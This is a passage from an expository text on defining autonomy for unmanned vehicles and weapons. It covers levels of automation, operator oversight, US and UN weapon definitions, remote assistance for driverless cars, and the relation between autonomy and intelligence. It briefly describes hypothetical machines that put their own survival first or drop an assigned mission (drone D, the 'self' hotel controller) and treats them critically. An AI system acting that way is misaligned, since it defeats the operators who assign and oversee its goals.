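A more useful test is what the vehicle does when an operator's instruction conflicts with the drive. If the vehicle always obeys, the operator ultimately decides the mission goal, wherever the drive came from. If it weighs the instruction against its drives and sometimes doesn't follow it, the vehicle has purposes of its own in a sense that its operator will notice. Unlike Fogel's definition, this test doesn't require knowing where a machine's purposes came from.

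Few buyers would want a vehicle that sets its own goals. Luck and d'Inverno warn that the strong view of autonomy could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles, and that many problems that suit agents don't require autonomous behavior at all. NIST's white paper makes a similar point with a hotel climate controller. A controller that learns the guests' habits needs fewer adjustments, but the white paper calls it "subserviently autonomous" because its users determine all its goals. A controller with a "self" would still try to satisfy the guests and the owner, but its main goal would be to prolong its own life, which a hotel has no reason to pay extra for.

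Survival is an especially awkward purpose for an unmanned vehicle, because the usual reason for leaving people off is that the trip is dangerous. The white paper contrasts a strategy of surviving whatever happens with one of pursuing particular goals whatever happens. A machine that persists with its goals may well destroy itself, but the white paper notes that losing one vehicle may save the rest of a squad. A mine-hunting vehicle with Blackburn's priorities would tend to move away from the mines the navy sent it to find.

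Blackburn's strongest example in favor of self-motivated machines is a communications network in which each robot has a drive to stay connected. When a robot loses its link, it might move, switch to another means of communicating or recruit other robots to help, without waiting for a central controller to notice the problem. By maintaining its own connection, each robot also helps the network. Blackburn thinks this scheme is more likely to succeed the more closely the robots' motivations match the network's purpose.

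Designers have to match a vehicle's motivations to its users' needs, and they can get this wrong. A relay drone with a drive for good connections might leave a valley where a patrol needs it and settle above a hilltop with a stronger signal. The patrol would then want to order it back. Luck and d'Inverno reach a similar position from theory. They hold that nobody outside can control a strongly autonomous agent, by definition, but its designers can build in motivations that constrain it. They add that such an agent needs more and better processing of information about its environment, because the control is on board.

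### Goals that operators assign

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics avoids these problems by including "as assigned by human operators" in its definition of an autonomous aircraft. In military work, people also set the goal in Bamberger's division of labor and in the top category of Clough's note.

There are practical reasons for this. A navy buys a vehicle to get a result, such as a map of the mines in a harbor. An assigned goal gives testers something to check and identifies a person responsible for sending the vehicle. Fogel gave another reason in the white paper that contains his definition. He argued that measures of performance must take the point of view of some social entity, because a task may be worth a great deal to one person and very little to another. The obvious point of view for an assigned goal is that of whoever assigned it, but if a vehicle sets its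 own purposes, it is unclear whose opinion should count.

However, this wording is too loose on its own because it also covers automatic vehicles. A cruise missile achieves a goal that people assigned, and so does drone A on a clear day. Supporters of the assigned-goal view need to add that the vehicle itself works out at least some of the means.

The word "goal" also covers instructions that differ widely in how much they specify. An instruction to hold a height of 100 meters assigns a goal, and an autopilot can achieve it. An instruction to photograph a pipeline leaves more open, and an instruction to keep the pipeline in good condition leaves much more. The vehicle would have to decide what counts as good condition, which faults matter most and when to stop looking. The operator would still have assigned the goal, but the vehicle would have specified much of it. A definition that mentions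 only who assigned the goal therefore covers both a simple autopilot and a vehicle that could carry out this last instruction, which nobody has yet built.

### Where one level's action becomes the next level's goal

Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks about each level of the goal hierarchy separately. NIST's white paper distinguishes the levels in its list of the features of an intelligent agent. Feature 9 defines a goal as the overall assignment that determines the purpose of a system's functioning. Under feature 10, an action the system chooses at a coarse level becomes the goal at the next, more detailed level. Each level therefore receives its goal from outside that level, though often from inside the machine.

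Drone C's mission planner might decide to cover the third section of the pipeline next. That decision is an action for the mission planner and a goal for the route planner, which chooses a series of waypoints. Each waypoint is a goal for the flight controller, which chooses the climbs and turns. The software generated all these goals except the top-level one, which the company set.

Two contributors to the 2002 workshop where Clough presented his paper illustrated this view with a bee and a can-picking robot. They wrote that everybody would agree a bee is autonomous, and that nobody doubts its activity serves the swarm's goal. The robot is also autonomous, within a goal its designer implanted, and they treated the designer as one more level above the robot. In artificial systems, the lower levels depend so strictly on the higher ones that engineers aim only for "bounded autonomy".

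They also explained that a level needs some freedom because a coarse plan leaves some events uncertain, and the level below has to deal with the details when they arise. Drone C can cope with the smoke because the company let the drone's software choose the route.

Blackburn holds that survival is the foundation of every autonomous agent's decisions and counts all animals as autonomous. The bee is also a problem for this view, because a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal to defend the colony. If the bee is autonomous, its purposes go beyond its own survival. The comparison with robots is imperfect, though, because no designer or operator can give a bee a new assignment.

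This view leaves the top of the hierarchy unexplained. The white paper acknowledges the gap by listing a "Feature X" after feature 10 and calling it unknown. Feature X stands for two questions: who creates the goal at the coarsest level, and whether a system can formulate a goal internally. The white paper tries to answer them by proposing that internal feedback, as well as feedback through the environment, gives rise to intention and attention, but this doesn't explain where a top-level goal would come from. For drones A, B and C, the company creates the top-level goal. Only drone D raises the second question.

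### The four drones under each view

The table applies the views to the drones on the pipeline. The last column gives the highest level of the goal hierarchy at which each drone's software makes the final decision during flight.

| Drone | Sets its own purposes (Fogel) | Keeps itself going (Blackburn) | Chooses among top-level goals (Covrigaru and Lindsay) | Achieves assigned goals unaided | Highest level it decides |
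|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, follows a fixed plan | No | No | No | Only if the plan holds | Movements |
| B, asks before each detour | No | No | No | Not once it needs a detour | Movements |
| C, takes its own detours | No | No | Only with several assigned goals | Yes | Tasks |
| D, can drop the job | Yes | No | Yes | Only while it keeps to the job | Mission goal |

No drone satisfies every view. C fails Blackburn's test because the company can switch it off and has to recharge it. D sets its own goals but also fails, because choosing to photograph birds doesn't recharge its battery. Supporters of self-set goals disagree because Fogel requires only that a machine can generate purposes, while Blackburn also requires that it can stay alive.

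D's "Yes" under Fogel depends on the assumption that its interest in birds came from neither the operator nor the designers. Engineers may have no way to build such a drone. If they gave D a general curiosity that happened to settle on birds, Luck and d'Inverno would still call it autonomous, because a motivation inside the drone generated the goal. On a strict reading of Fogel, it would not be autonomous, because the curiosity would itself be an instruction from outside.

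### Measuring survival

A metric for autonomy based on self-set goals existed before the Air Force sought one. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the mid-1990s, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher and Mark Tilden, who built simple robots from analog circuits, devised a scale called the Mobility, Acquisition and Protection (MAP) space. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists the three "survival laws" behind it: a machine must protect its existence, acquire more energy than it exerts, and show directed motion.

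Hasslacher and Tilden wanted machines that would last for years, partly because they thought it difficult and undesirable to make machines that reproduce. A machine that lasts for years has to draw power from its surroundings, which at ordinary sizes usually means sunlight. For a small solar robot that nobody intends to visit again, survival is a sensible thing to measure. MAP rates a machine on three separate axes, as Clough reproduced them:

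| Level | Mobility | Acquisition of energy | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Moves only when an outside force moves it | Runs on a store that it cannot replenish | More fragile than its surroundings |
| 0 | Cannot move | Neither consumes nor delivers energy | As strong as its surroundings |
| 1 | Moves deliberately in one dimension | Takes outside energy directly when available | Flees or hides |
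| 2 | Moves deliberately in two dimensions | Extracts, stores and uses outside energy efficiently | Fights or flees |
| 3 | Moves deliberately in three dimensions | Uses focused tactics to get energy | Fights or flees tactically |
| 4 | Can move in two modes, using tools, vehicles or special design features | Uses planned tactics to get energy | Uses tools, vehicles or materials to fight or flee |
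| Top | Human | Human | Human |

The axes correspond closely to Blackburn's concerns with energy, hazards and movement. They also allow comparisons between very different things, such as the ant, human and toaster that Clough showed on one chart. He thought MAP worked well for Tilden's robots.

The scale did not work for the Air Force. Every unmanned aircraft scored 3 for mobility, because it flies, and negative for acquisition, because it carries fuel that it can't replace by itself. Only the protection score varied, from 0 for an airframe strong enough to absorb damage to 4 for groups of aircraft that deliberately attack missile sites. Clough added that the scale ignored cooperation between aircraft and did not relate an aircraft's autonomy to its ability to perform useful missions.

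His most damaging objection was that MAP would give a remotely piloted aircraft the same score as an autonomous one flying the same mission. MAP rates what a machine can do to survive, regardless of who directs it. An aircraft that a ground pilot steers out of danger gets as much credit for protection as one that escapes by itself.

This would be a fault even if the Air Force had accepted Fogel's definition, because an aircraft that a person steers throughout the flight has as few purposes of its own as any aircraft. The pipeline drones show the same problem. All four get a 3 for mobility and a negative score for acquisition, and D gets no extra credit for abandoning the inspection to photograph birds. If the company fitted solar panels to drone A, A's acquisition score would rise above D's, even though A would still follow waypoints that somebody typed in before takeoff.

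A measure of self-set goals would have to record something else, such as how often a vehicle adopts a mission goal that nobody gave it or declines one that its operator assigned. Testers could count both, but a research manager who wanted aircraft that could replace pilots would want both counts to be zero.

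## What it means to work without operator oversight

Most aerospace engineers would call drone C autonomous because it finishes an assigned job without an operator overseeing it. But an operator can do at least five different things for a vehicle, and "without operator oversight" can rule out any of them:

- steering, or choosing the vehicle's movements from moment to moment
- approving each decision before the vehicle acts on it
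- monitoring what the vehicle does
- holding a veto, or the power to recall the vehicle
- keeping in contact at all, if only to send weather reports or receive pictures

An operator can do some of these without the others. Someone who receives C's pictures over a one-way link can monitor the drone but not stop it. Another operator might ignore the drone until a farmer phones to complain, and then recall it. B's operator could answer requests for approval on a phone without monitoring the drone in between.

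The word "without" is ambiguous too. It can mean that nobody oversees the vehicle on a given flight, that nobody needs to, or that nobody can. NIST's definition of a fully autonomous vehicle depends on what happens during the mission, which the vehicle must complete without human intervention. Under EU drone law, a flight is autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. The US military's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do if nobody intervenes. Drone C would pass a test like the US one even while its operator watched, ready to stop it. Drone A with its radio removed would fit the wording of the EU law, though it would still turn back at the first sign of smoke.

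### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale for ranking these arrangements came from work on undersea vehicles. Radio waves barely travel through seawater, so a submersible without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 meters per second. If the vehicle is 3 km away, its operator sees the result of a command at least four seconds after giving it, which makes steering by hand slow and awkward. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT studied how a person and a computer could share the work instead. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), contains the scale, which Clough's librarians missed. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a revised version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000).

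| Level | What the computer does, 1978 | What the computer does, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only carries out what the human hands over | Gives no help |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Works out options and suggests one | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the human may or may not take | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Selects an action and takes it if the human approves | Acts on its suggestion if the human approves |
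| 6 | Selects an action and gives the human plenty of time to stop it | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if the human asks | Acts and reports if the human asks |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it decides to | Acts and reports if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Decides everything and ignores the human |

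Drone B is at level 5, which corresponds to the "mother-may-I" aircraft among Clough's four categories. Drone C could be at any level from 6 to 9, depending on how its software deals with the operator. If C announces a detour and waits ten seconds for an objection, it is at level 6. If it takes the detour and then sends a message, it is at level 7.

The operator can veto an action at level 6 but not at level 7, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator finds out afterwards. C could therefore move up two levels if the company turned off C's messages, without any change in the decisions it makes or how well it makes them. At level 10 in the 1978 version, the computer also decides whether the job should be done. Only drone D has that power over the mission goal. The 2000 version of level 10 leaves out that decision and describes a computer that ignores the human.

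A veto is also useful only if the operator has enough time to use it. Suppose C flies at 15 meters per second and detects smoke 300 meters ahead. It will reach the smoke in 20 seconds, and it needs some of that time to turn. An operator who is watching C can judge the detour in that time, but one who is dealing with another drone probably can't. Both operators formally have a veto, but the 1978 condition of "plenty of time" may hold for only one of them.

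The scale leaves out monitoring, except for what the computer reports to the operator. It also leaves out whether the operator can order the drone home, which may still be possible when the operator has no say over individual detours.

### Four stages of work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens noticed that the ten levels mainly describe decisions and actions, although a computer can also take over the work that comes before a decision. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and implementing it. These stages closely match the steps of the control loop in Marra and McNeil's robot. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage.

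Drone B has a high level of automation at three of the four stages. Its sensors collect data and its software maps the smoke without help. It needs a person only to select the action, and once the operator approves a detour, the drone flies it on its own. A remotely steered drone with an excellent smoke-mapping program would also have a high level of automation in analysis, but a low level at the other stages. Anyone who says that either drone works "without oversight" therefore has to say at which stage.

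The division also shows how an operator's approval can become a formality. If B's software maps the smoke, discards the routes it classifies as unsafe and shows one detour, the operator has no other route to compare it with. The operator could refuse the detour, but only by relying on a map that the same software drew. A person still formally makes the decision, but the software has already determined most of it at the analysis stage, where nobody was checking.

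Parasuraman and colleagues thought designers should choose levels of automation by first considering how it affects the people who work with it. People may stop checking a reliable machine, lose track of the situation or lose the skill to take over. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a mistake could do. For air traffic control, the researchers recommended high levels of automation for gathering and analyzing information, provided that it was reliable. They thought the computer should at most suggest a decision in risky situations.

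### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a shorter scale. A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until the person tells it to, "on the loop" if it acts by itself while a person supervises and can override it, and "out of the loop" if it acts with no human input. Human Rights Watch's report *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied these terms to weapons and helped spread them. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to levels 1 to 5 on the 2000 version of the ten levels, "on the loop" to level 6, and "out of the loop" to levels 7 to 10.

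The terms don't specify which loop the speaker means. C's operator is out of the loop that keeps the drone level and the loop that picks its route, but in the loop that sets its mission goal. Human Rights Watch also recognized that a person can be on the loop in name only. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the supervisor was effectively out of the loop.

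US policy does not require a human in the loop for weapons, though people often assume it does, and the phrase never appeared in Defense Department policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The think tank published the piece before the department revised its rules in 2023.

### Able to act alone and allowed to

The scales put drones B and C at different levels even if they are equally capable and differ only in the setting that makes B wait for approval. *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2004), by Jeffrey Bradshaw of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and colleagues, separates the two properties involved. It distinguishes self-sufficiency, which is how far a machine can take care of itself, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control.

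B is self-sufficient when it meets smoke, but not self-directed. It can make sense to keep a drone in that state, for example when nobody has tested its new planner over a town. Current US rules can also require a company to post observers along the 40 km pipeline, even if its drones could fly the whole route unaided.

The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. If the company launches drone A near the fires and leaves it unsupervised, A has plenty of freedom, but all it can do about smoke is turn back. If smoke then closes in behind it as well, it has no rule for that and no operator to direct it. A later paper on coactive design by Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues associates this combination with too much trust in the machine, and B's combination with too little reliance on it. They add that giving a machine a lot of both freedom and ability also causes a problem, because the people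 working with it may not be able to tell what it is doing.

Self-sufficiency also depends on the task and the conditions. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw and three colleagues argue that no machine or person can perform independently in every situation. C can cope with smoke, but perhaps not with ice on its propellers. A statement that C can act alone is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and conditions.

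A single test flight doesn't separate the two properties. If testers count how often the operator had to act, B scores badly even with an excellent planner. To find out whether B can cope by itself, they have to change the setting and fly it again.

### Lost radio links

A vehicle can also end up without oversight because its radio link fails. This changes its self-directedness but not its self-sufficiency. When a hill blocks drone B's link, no operator can steer it, approve its plans, watch it or call it back. B then fits the strictest reading of "without operator oversight", although its planner is no better than before.

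Designers usually prepare for a lost connection with a lost-link procedure. The aircraft may climb to regain the signal, circle for a set time, fly back to its launch point or land. People choose these responses before the flight, so an aircraft that follows them is automatic in Clough's sense. A software fault can stop the procedure from working. In August 2010 operators in southern Maryland lost contact with a Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, which then flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The New York Times reported that a software problem had kept it from following its instructions to return. Nobody was controlling the Fire Scout for that half hour, but it would be odd to say that this made it more autonomous than it was before takeoff.

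Under EASA's guidance on EU law, an operation is autonomous only if somebody planned it without the possibility of the remote pilot intervening. The guidance excludes flight phases in which the pilot can't intervene because the command link has failed or the aircraft is following an emergency procedure, although the EU's definition of an autonomous operation alone seems to cover them.

It seems right to distinguish planned operation without oversight from operation after a lost link. When a company plans a flight without oversight, someone has judged that the vehicle can handle what it is likely to meet, and regulators can ask for the evidence. A failed link removes the operator whether or not anyone has made that judgment. The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons applied the same reasoning to the more serious decision of selecting targets. It required that semi-autonomous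 weapons on unmanned platforms be unable to select new targets themselves if communications failed.

Loss of contact can also be part of the plan. A submersible sent under sea ice may be out of touch for days, so its designer has to make it able to manage alone for that long.

### The US definition of an autonomous weapon

Weapons law has had to define "without intervention" more precisely than engineering has. The US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023 and replaced the 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ..." Lawyers still quoted this definition as current in the summer of 2026, for example in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). The directive also covers weapons on crewed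 platforms, so an aircraft with a pilot aboard can carry an autonomous weapon.

In the directive's definition, "further" implies that a person has intervened at least once, by activating the weapon. "Can" makes the definition depend on what the weapon is able to do, whether or not anyone is watching. The directive explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a defensive gun that selects incoming missiles by itself is autonomous even if a sailor is standing by to override it.

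Under the American definition, a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a ship the operator chose is semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back after launch. The classification depends on who selects the target, which is one decision in the goal hierarchy, and not on who steers the weapon or whether anyone can stop it.

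This can make a system hard to classify from a description of its abilities. JURIST's example of hardware in this category is the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. It detects and tracks threats such as drones and automatically aims a gun at them. Under the directive's definition, it is an autonomous weapon only if it can also choose and fire at a target without a person's approval.

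The directive separately requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for UN talks, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. It adds that less human involvement might sometimes be better. A commander could exercise this judgment before launch, by limiting the area, time and kind of target, and have no oversight of the weapon afterwards.

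Some people in Washington are dissatisfied with these terms. Tan (July 2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the terms needed an update, when there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

### The definition in the UN talks

More than a hundred states have discussed the same problem for over ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. On September 4, 2026, the treaty's expert group agreed by consensus on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The description covers weapons and other technology that work together and can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", resulting in loss of life.

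Unlike the American definition, this one omits the word "further" before "intervention". Read literally, it might cover nothing, since a person always switches the weapon on and tells it what to look for. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, examines this problem in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). An operator typically gives the weapon a target profile, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the weapon searches an area for a match. If "selecting a target" includes choosing the profile, then people and machines select the target together. If it means only finding a particular vehicle, the machine does it alone, but only because the definition leaves out the human part. Sari argues that the definition should depend on how the operator and the system divide the work.

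This is the goal hierarchy again, with a person at one level and software at the next, and it has a direct legal consequence. The laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. An operator who picks a specific ship can do this before launch, but one who picks a category cannot, because the weapon has yet to find the vehicle it will attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as Sari reads it, wants operators to complete the verification before launch anyway. Sari concludes that they can't, so the duty continues after the weapon is active. On that view, a weapon may operate without oversight while somebody still has a legal duty that only oversight, or software able to verify targets, could fulfil.

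Sari criticizes the wording on other grounds in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. They excluded a military weather station, because a missile battery can use its data but can also fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the components operate together. In a network, one sensor may find the target, another machine may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change from hour to hour. This makes it hard to say in advance what "the system" is. It is also hard to say who is operating it, since a person who supervises one aircraft may have no view of the others.

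Because the text refers to what a system is capable of, a weapon could qualify even while its operator approves every shot, if requiring approval is only a setting. Drones B and C would then be in the same category. That makes some sense for a treaty, because an army could change the setting during a war. But it makes the definition a poor description of how anyone is using the weapon.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defended a draft of the definition as workable and asked states not to narrow it. The same draft required human judgment and control over these weapons. A weapon can fit the definition and still meet this requirement because people can exercise control in advance, by limiting its targets and by testing it to make its behavior predictable. Russia also accepts that humans should control such weapons, but its delegate told a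 preparatory meeting that each state should decide how, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript.

The definition is not yet legally binding. The treaty's review conference ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, so the final text instructs states to "elaborate" an instrument. The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will states decide whether to make it a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

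### Driverless taxis that ask for advice

Many driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel but can call on people in an office for help. The engineering society SAE International distinguishes two kinds of help in J3016, its standard defining the levels of driving automation. In remote driving, a person elsewhere does some or all of the driving in real time. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice when the car meets a situation it can't manage, and the car continues to drive itself. The standard also discourages the word "autonomous" for road vehicles, and it considers a vehicle cooperative if it depends on communication or cooperation with others outside it.

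Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, says that it uses only the advisory kind in normal service. A car sends a question to an agent, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or proposes a path, which the car's software can reject. In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that the agents give guidance and do not drive the cars. The company later told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is more than 40 cars for each agent, so the agents can't be watching every car continuously.

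Tesla, by contrast, told Markey that its remote staff may take direct control of a car at low speed as a last resort. A single trip may therefore include both remote driving and less direct help. Markey complained that the companies he questioned would not disclose how often their cars needed assistance.

Waymo's human agents can suggest an action, but the car need not follow it. This reverses the roles at level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer makes suggestions to the human. Often the agent helps the car interpret what it sees instead of suggesting an action. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, this is human help with analyzing information.

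Help from a human agent can still determine what the car does, whoever is considered the driver. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus in January 2026 and asked an agent whether the bus had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The car had been right to stop, and the agent's answer caused the violation.

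So whether such a car is without oversight depends on which of the five things one means. Nobody steers it, at least in Waymo's normal service, and nobody monitors it continuously. But it is in constant contact with the company, and for some decisions it waits for a person's answer, which comes close to asking for approval. It resembles drone B at those moments and drone C for the rest of the trip.

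Unlike a supervised vehicle, the car also relies on its own software to determine when to involve a person. An operator who monitors a drone can notice a mistake that the drone's software has missed, but a remote agent who waits for questions will normally hear only about problems that the car's software has detected. If the software misreads a junction with high confidence, it sends no request. Remote assistance therefore protects less well than oversight against the car's own errors, even though people are available all day.

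Waymo's cars still depend on help from remote human agents. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. The cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Some cars also asked an agent for confirmation. Each car needs such help only occasionally on ordinary days, but during the power failure so many asked at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting in the street for answers added to the congestion.

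## How intelligence and autonomy differ, and how they are connected

During the San Francisco power failure, some of Waymo's cars requested confirmation from a person before crossing a dark junction. Such a car lacked intelligence if its software could not interpret the junction, but lacked only permission if the software had interpreted it correctly and had to check anyway. A bystander could not have told which was missing, because the car held up traffic in both cases. Testers face the same difficulty until they define intelligence, and engineers' definitions of intelligence closely resemble their definitions of autonomy.

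### Definitions of intelligence

James Albus, who worked on robot systems at NIST, defined intelligence as a system's ability to "act appropriately in an uncertain environment" in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991), and NIST's white paper adopted his definition. An action is appropriate if it increases the probability of success, and success means achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. When drone C meets smoke, a detour is appropriate if it improves the drone's chance of bringing home a complete set of pictures.

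Albus wanted the definition of intelligence to cover everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer possible, and from an insect to Einstein. It includes a robot that spot-welds car bodies and a duck that lands in a high wind. At a minimum, a system has to sense its environment, make decisions and control its actions. It doesn't have to learn, because many animals act intelligently on instinct alone. Natural selection sets an animal's ultimate goal, and designers, programmers and operators usually set a machine's. Because the goal comes from outside the system, a machine doesn't need purposes of its own to be intelligent in this sense.

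Lawrence Fogel, whose definition of autonomy Clough quoted, proposed measuring a system's intelligence by the diversity of purposes it can achieve over a range of environments. He made the proposal in an e-mail of May 2000 that NIST printed in its white paper. By this measure, a drone that can inspect pipelines, count cattle and search for lost hikers, in fog as well as sunshine, is more intelligent than one that can only inspect pipelines on clear days. Autonomy, by Fogel's definition, depends on whether the machine generated its purposes itself. A drone could therefore be highly intelligent without being autonomous at all, if it were very good at carrying out other people's purposes.

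Two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, expressed an idea much like Fogel's mathematically. After surveying about 70 definitions, they described intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, so a tester sets a particular goal by choosing what earns the reward. The intelligence of an agent π is then:

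Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth.

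Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10 to come next. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and predicts 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score. It would collect a lot of reward at chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learning program scores higher. It records the rewards that followed each action in each situation. Then, 90% of the time, it picks the action that looks best, and otherwise it picks one at random. It would lose every chess game against Deep Blue, but it can find at least some of the patterns in a huge number of other environments.

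Legg and Hutter, like Albus, judge an action by its chance of success, not its result. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note only by answering "Yes". By the 13th note an intelligent player will have settled on "Yes", but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "No" and survive by "dumb luck". Similarly, a drone does not show intelligence just by flying into smoke and coming out undamaged, so testers can't learn much from a single flight.

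Nobody can calculate Υ for a real aircraft, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. An exact score wouldn't help the Air Force much either, because it would mostly reflect performance in very simple, abstract environments, and the Air Force cares about a few complicated ones.

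### How close the definitions come

In *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy* (2020), the control engineer Panos Antsaklis calls a system autonomous if it can achieve a set of goals under a set of uncertainties "by itself, without external intervention". The system is autonomous only with respect to those goals and uncertainties. He compares the word to "optimal", which means little until somebody specifies what to optimize and under what constraints.

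Uncertainty is essential to this definition. Without it, Antsaklis argues, engineers could program everything in advance. He contrasts an airport train with a car in a city. The train runs on rails that nobody is likely to cross, so its main uncertainty is how long passengers take to get on and off. The car has to deal with pedestrians, other drivers, traffic lights, and weather that affects its sensors and its brakes. Driverless trains were therefore much easier to build than driverless cars.

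The table sets his definition beside the three definitions of intelligence.

| Source | Term defined | What the system achieves | Conditions | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albus | Intelligence | Subgoals that support its ultimate goal | An uncertain environment | Not specified |
| Fogel | Intelligence | A diversity of purposes | A range of environments | Not specified |
| Legg and Hutter | Intelligence | Goals, in the form of reward | A wide range of environments | Not specified |
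| Antsaklis | Autonomy | A set of goals | Uncertainties in the system and its environment | None |

Apart from the last column and two smaller differences, Antsaklis's definition of autonomy could almost be a definition of intelligence. He includes uncertainties inside the machine, such as a failing engine, as well as those in its surroundings. He also accepts a single goal, so Deep Blue could count as autonomous at playing chess even though its universal intelligence is very low. But a system that can achieve more goals under more uncertainties is both more autonomous by his definition and more intelligent by Fogel's.

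Autonomy differs from intelligence mainly in the condition "without external intervention", and what counts as external depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be anything, even a human pressing keys. If testers treat a remotely steered aircraft and its pilot as one agent, the pair may be very intelligent, but if they treat the aircraft alone as the agent, the pilot becomes part of its environment.

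NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals "while operating independently of external control", and allows a system to include people. Terry Fong (2018), who led NASA's taxonomy team, points out that software can make people more autonomous from other people. By this definition, astronauts and their spacecraft would together form an autonomous system if onboard software helped the astronauts diagnose a fault without calling Earth. For an unmanned vehicle, most engineers count the operator as outside the system.

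The choice of boundary matters most when a machine asks for help. If the agent is drone B alone, the operator's answer to a request is one more observation in Legg and Hutter's model, so an agent that asks at the right moments will collect more reward and score higher. For Antsaklis, the more outside intervention a system needs, the lower its autonomy. A car that recognizes a junction it can't interpret and asks about it shows more intelligence than one that drives on without asking, but less autonomy than one that can work out the junction for itself.

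### Whether intelligence is a means to autonomy

Clough held that autonomy and intelligence are separate, and that the Air Force would learn little from measuring intelligence. His conclusion is harder to defend because the definitions are similar. Under Albus's definition of intelligence, measuring how well an aircraft does its job without help means measuring its intelligence under that condition. The workshop that Clough criticized had used Albus's definition, so part of the disagreement was over what "intelligence" means.

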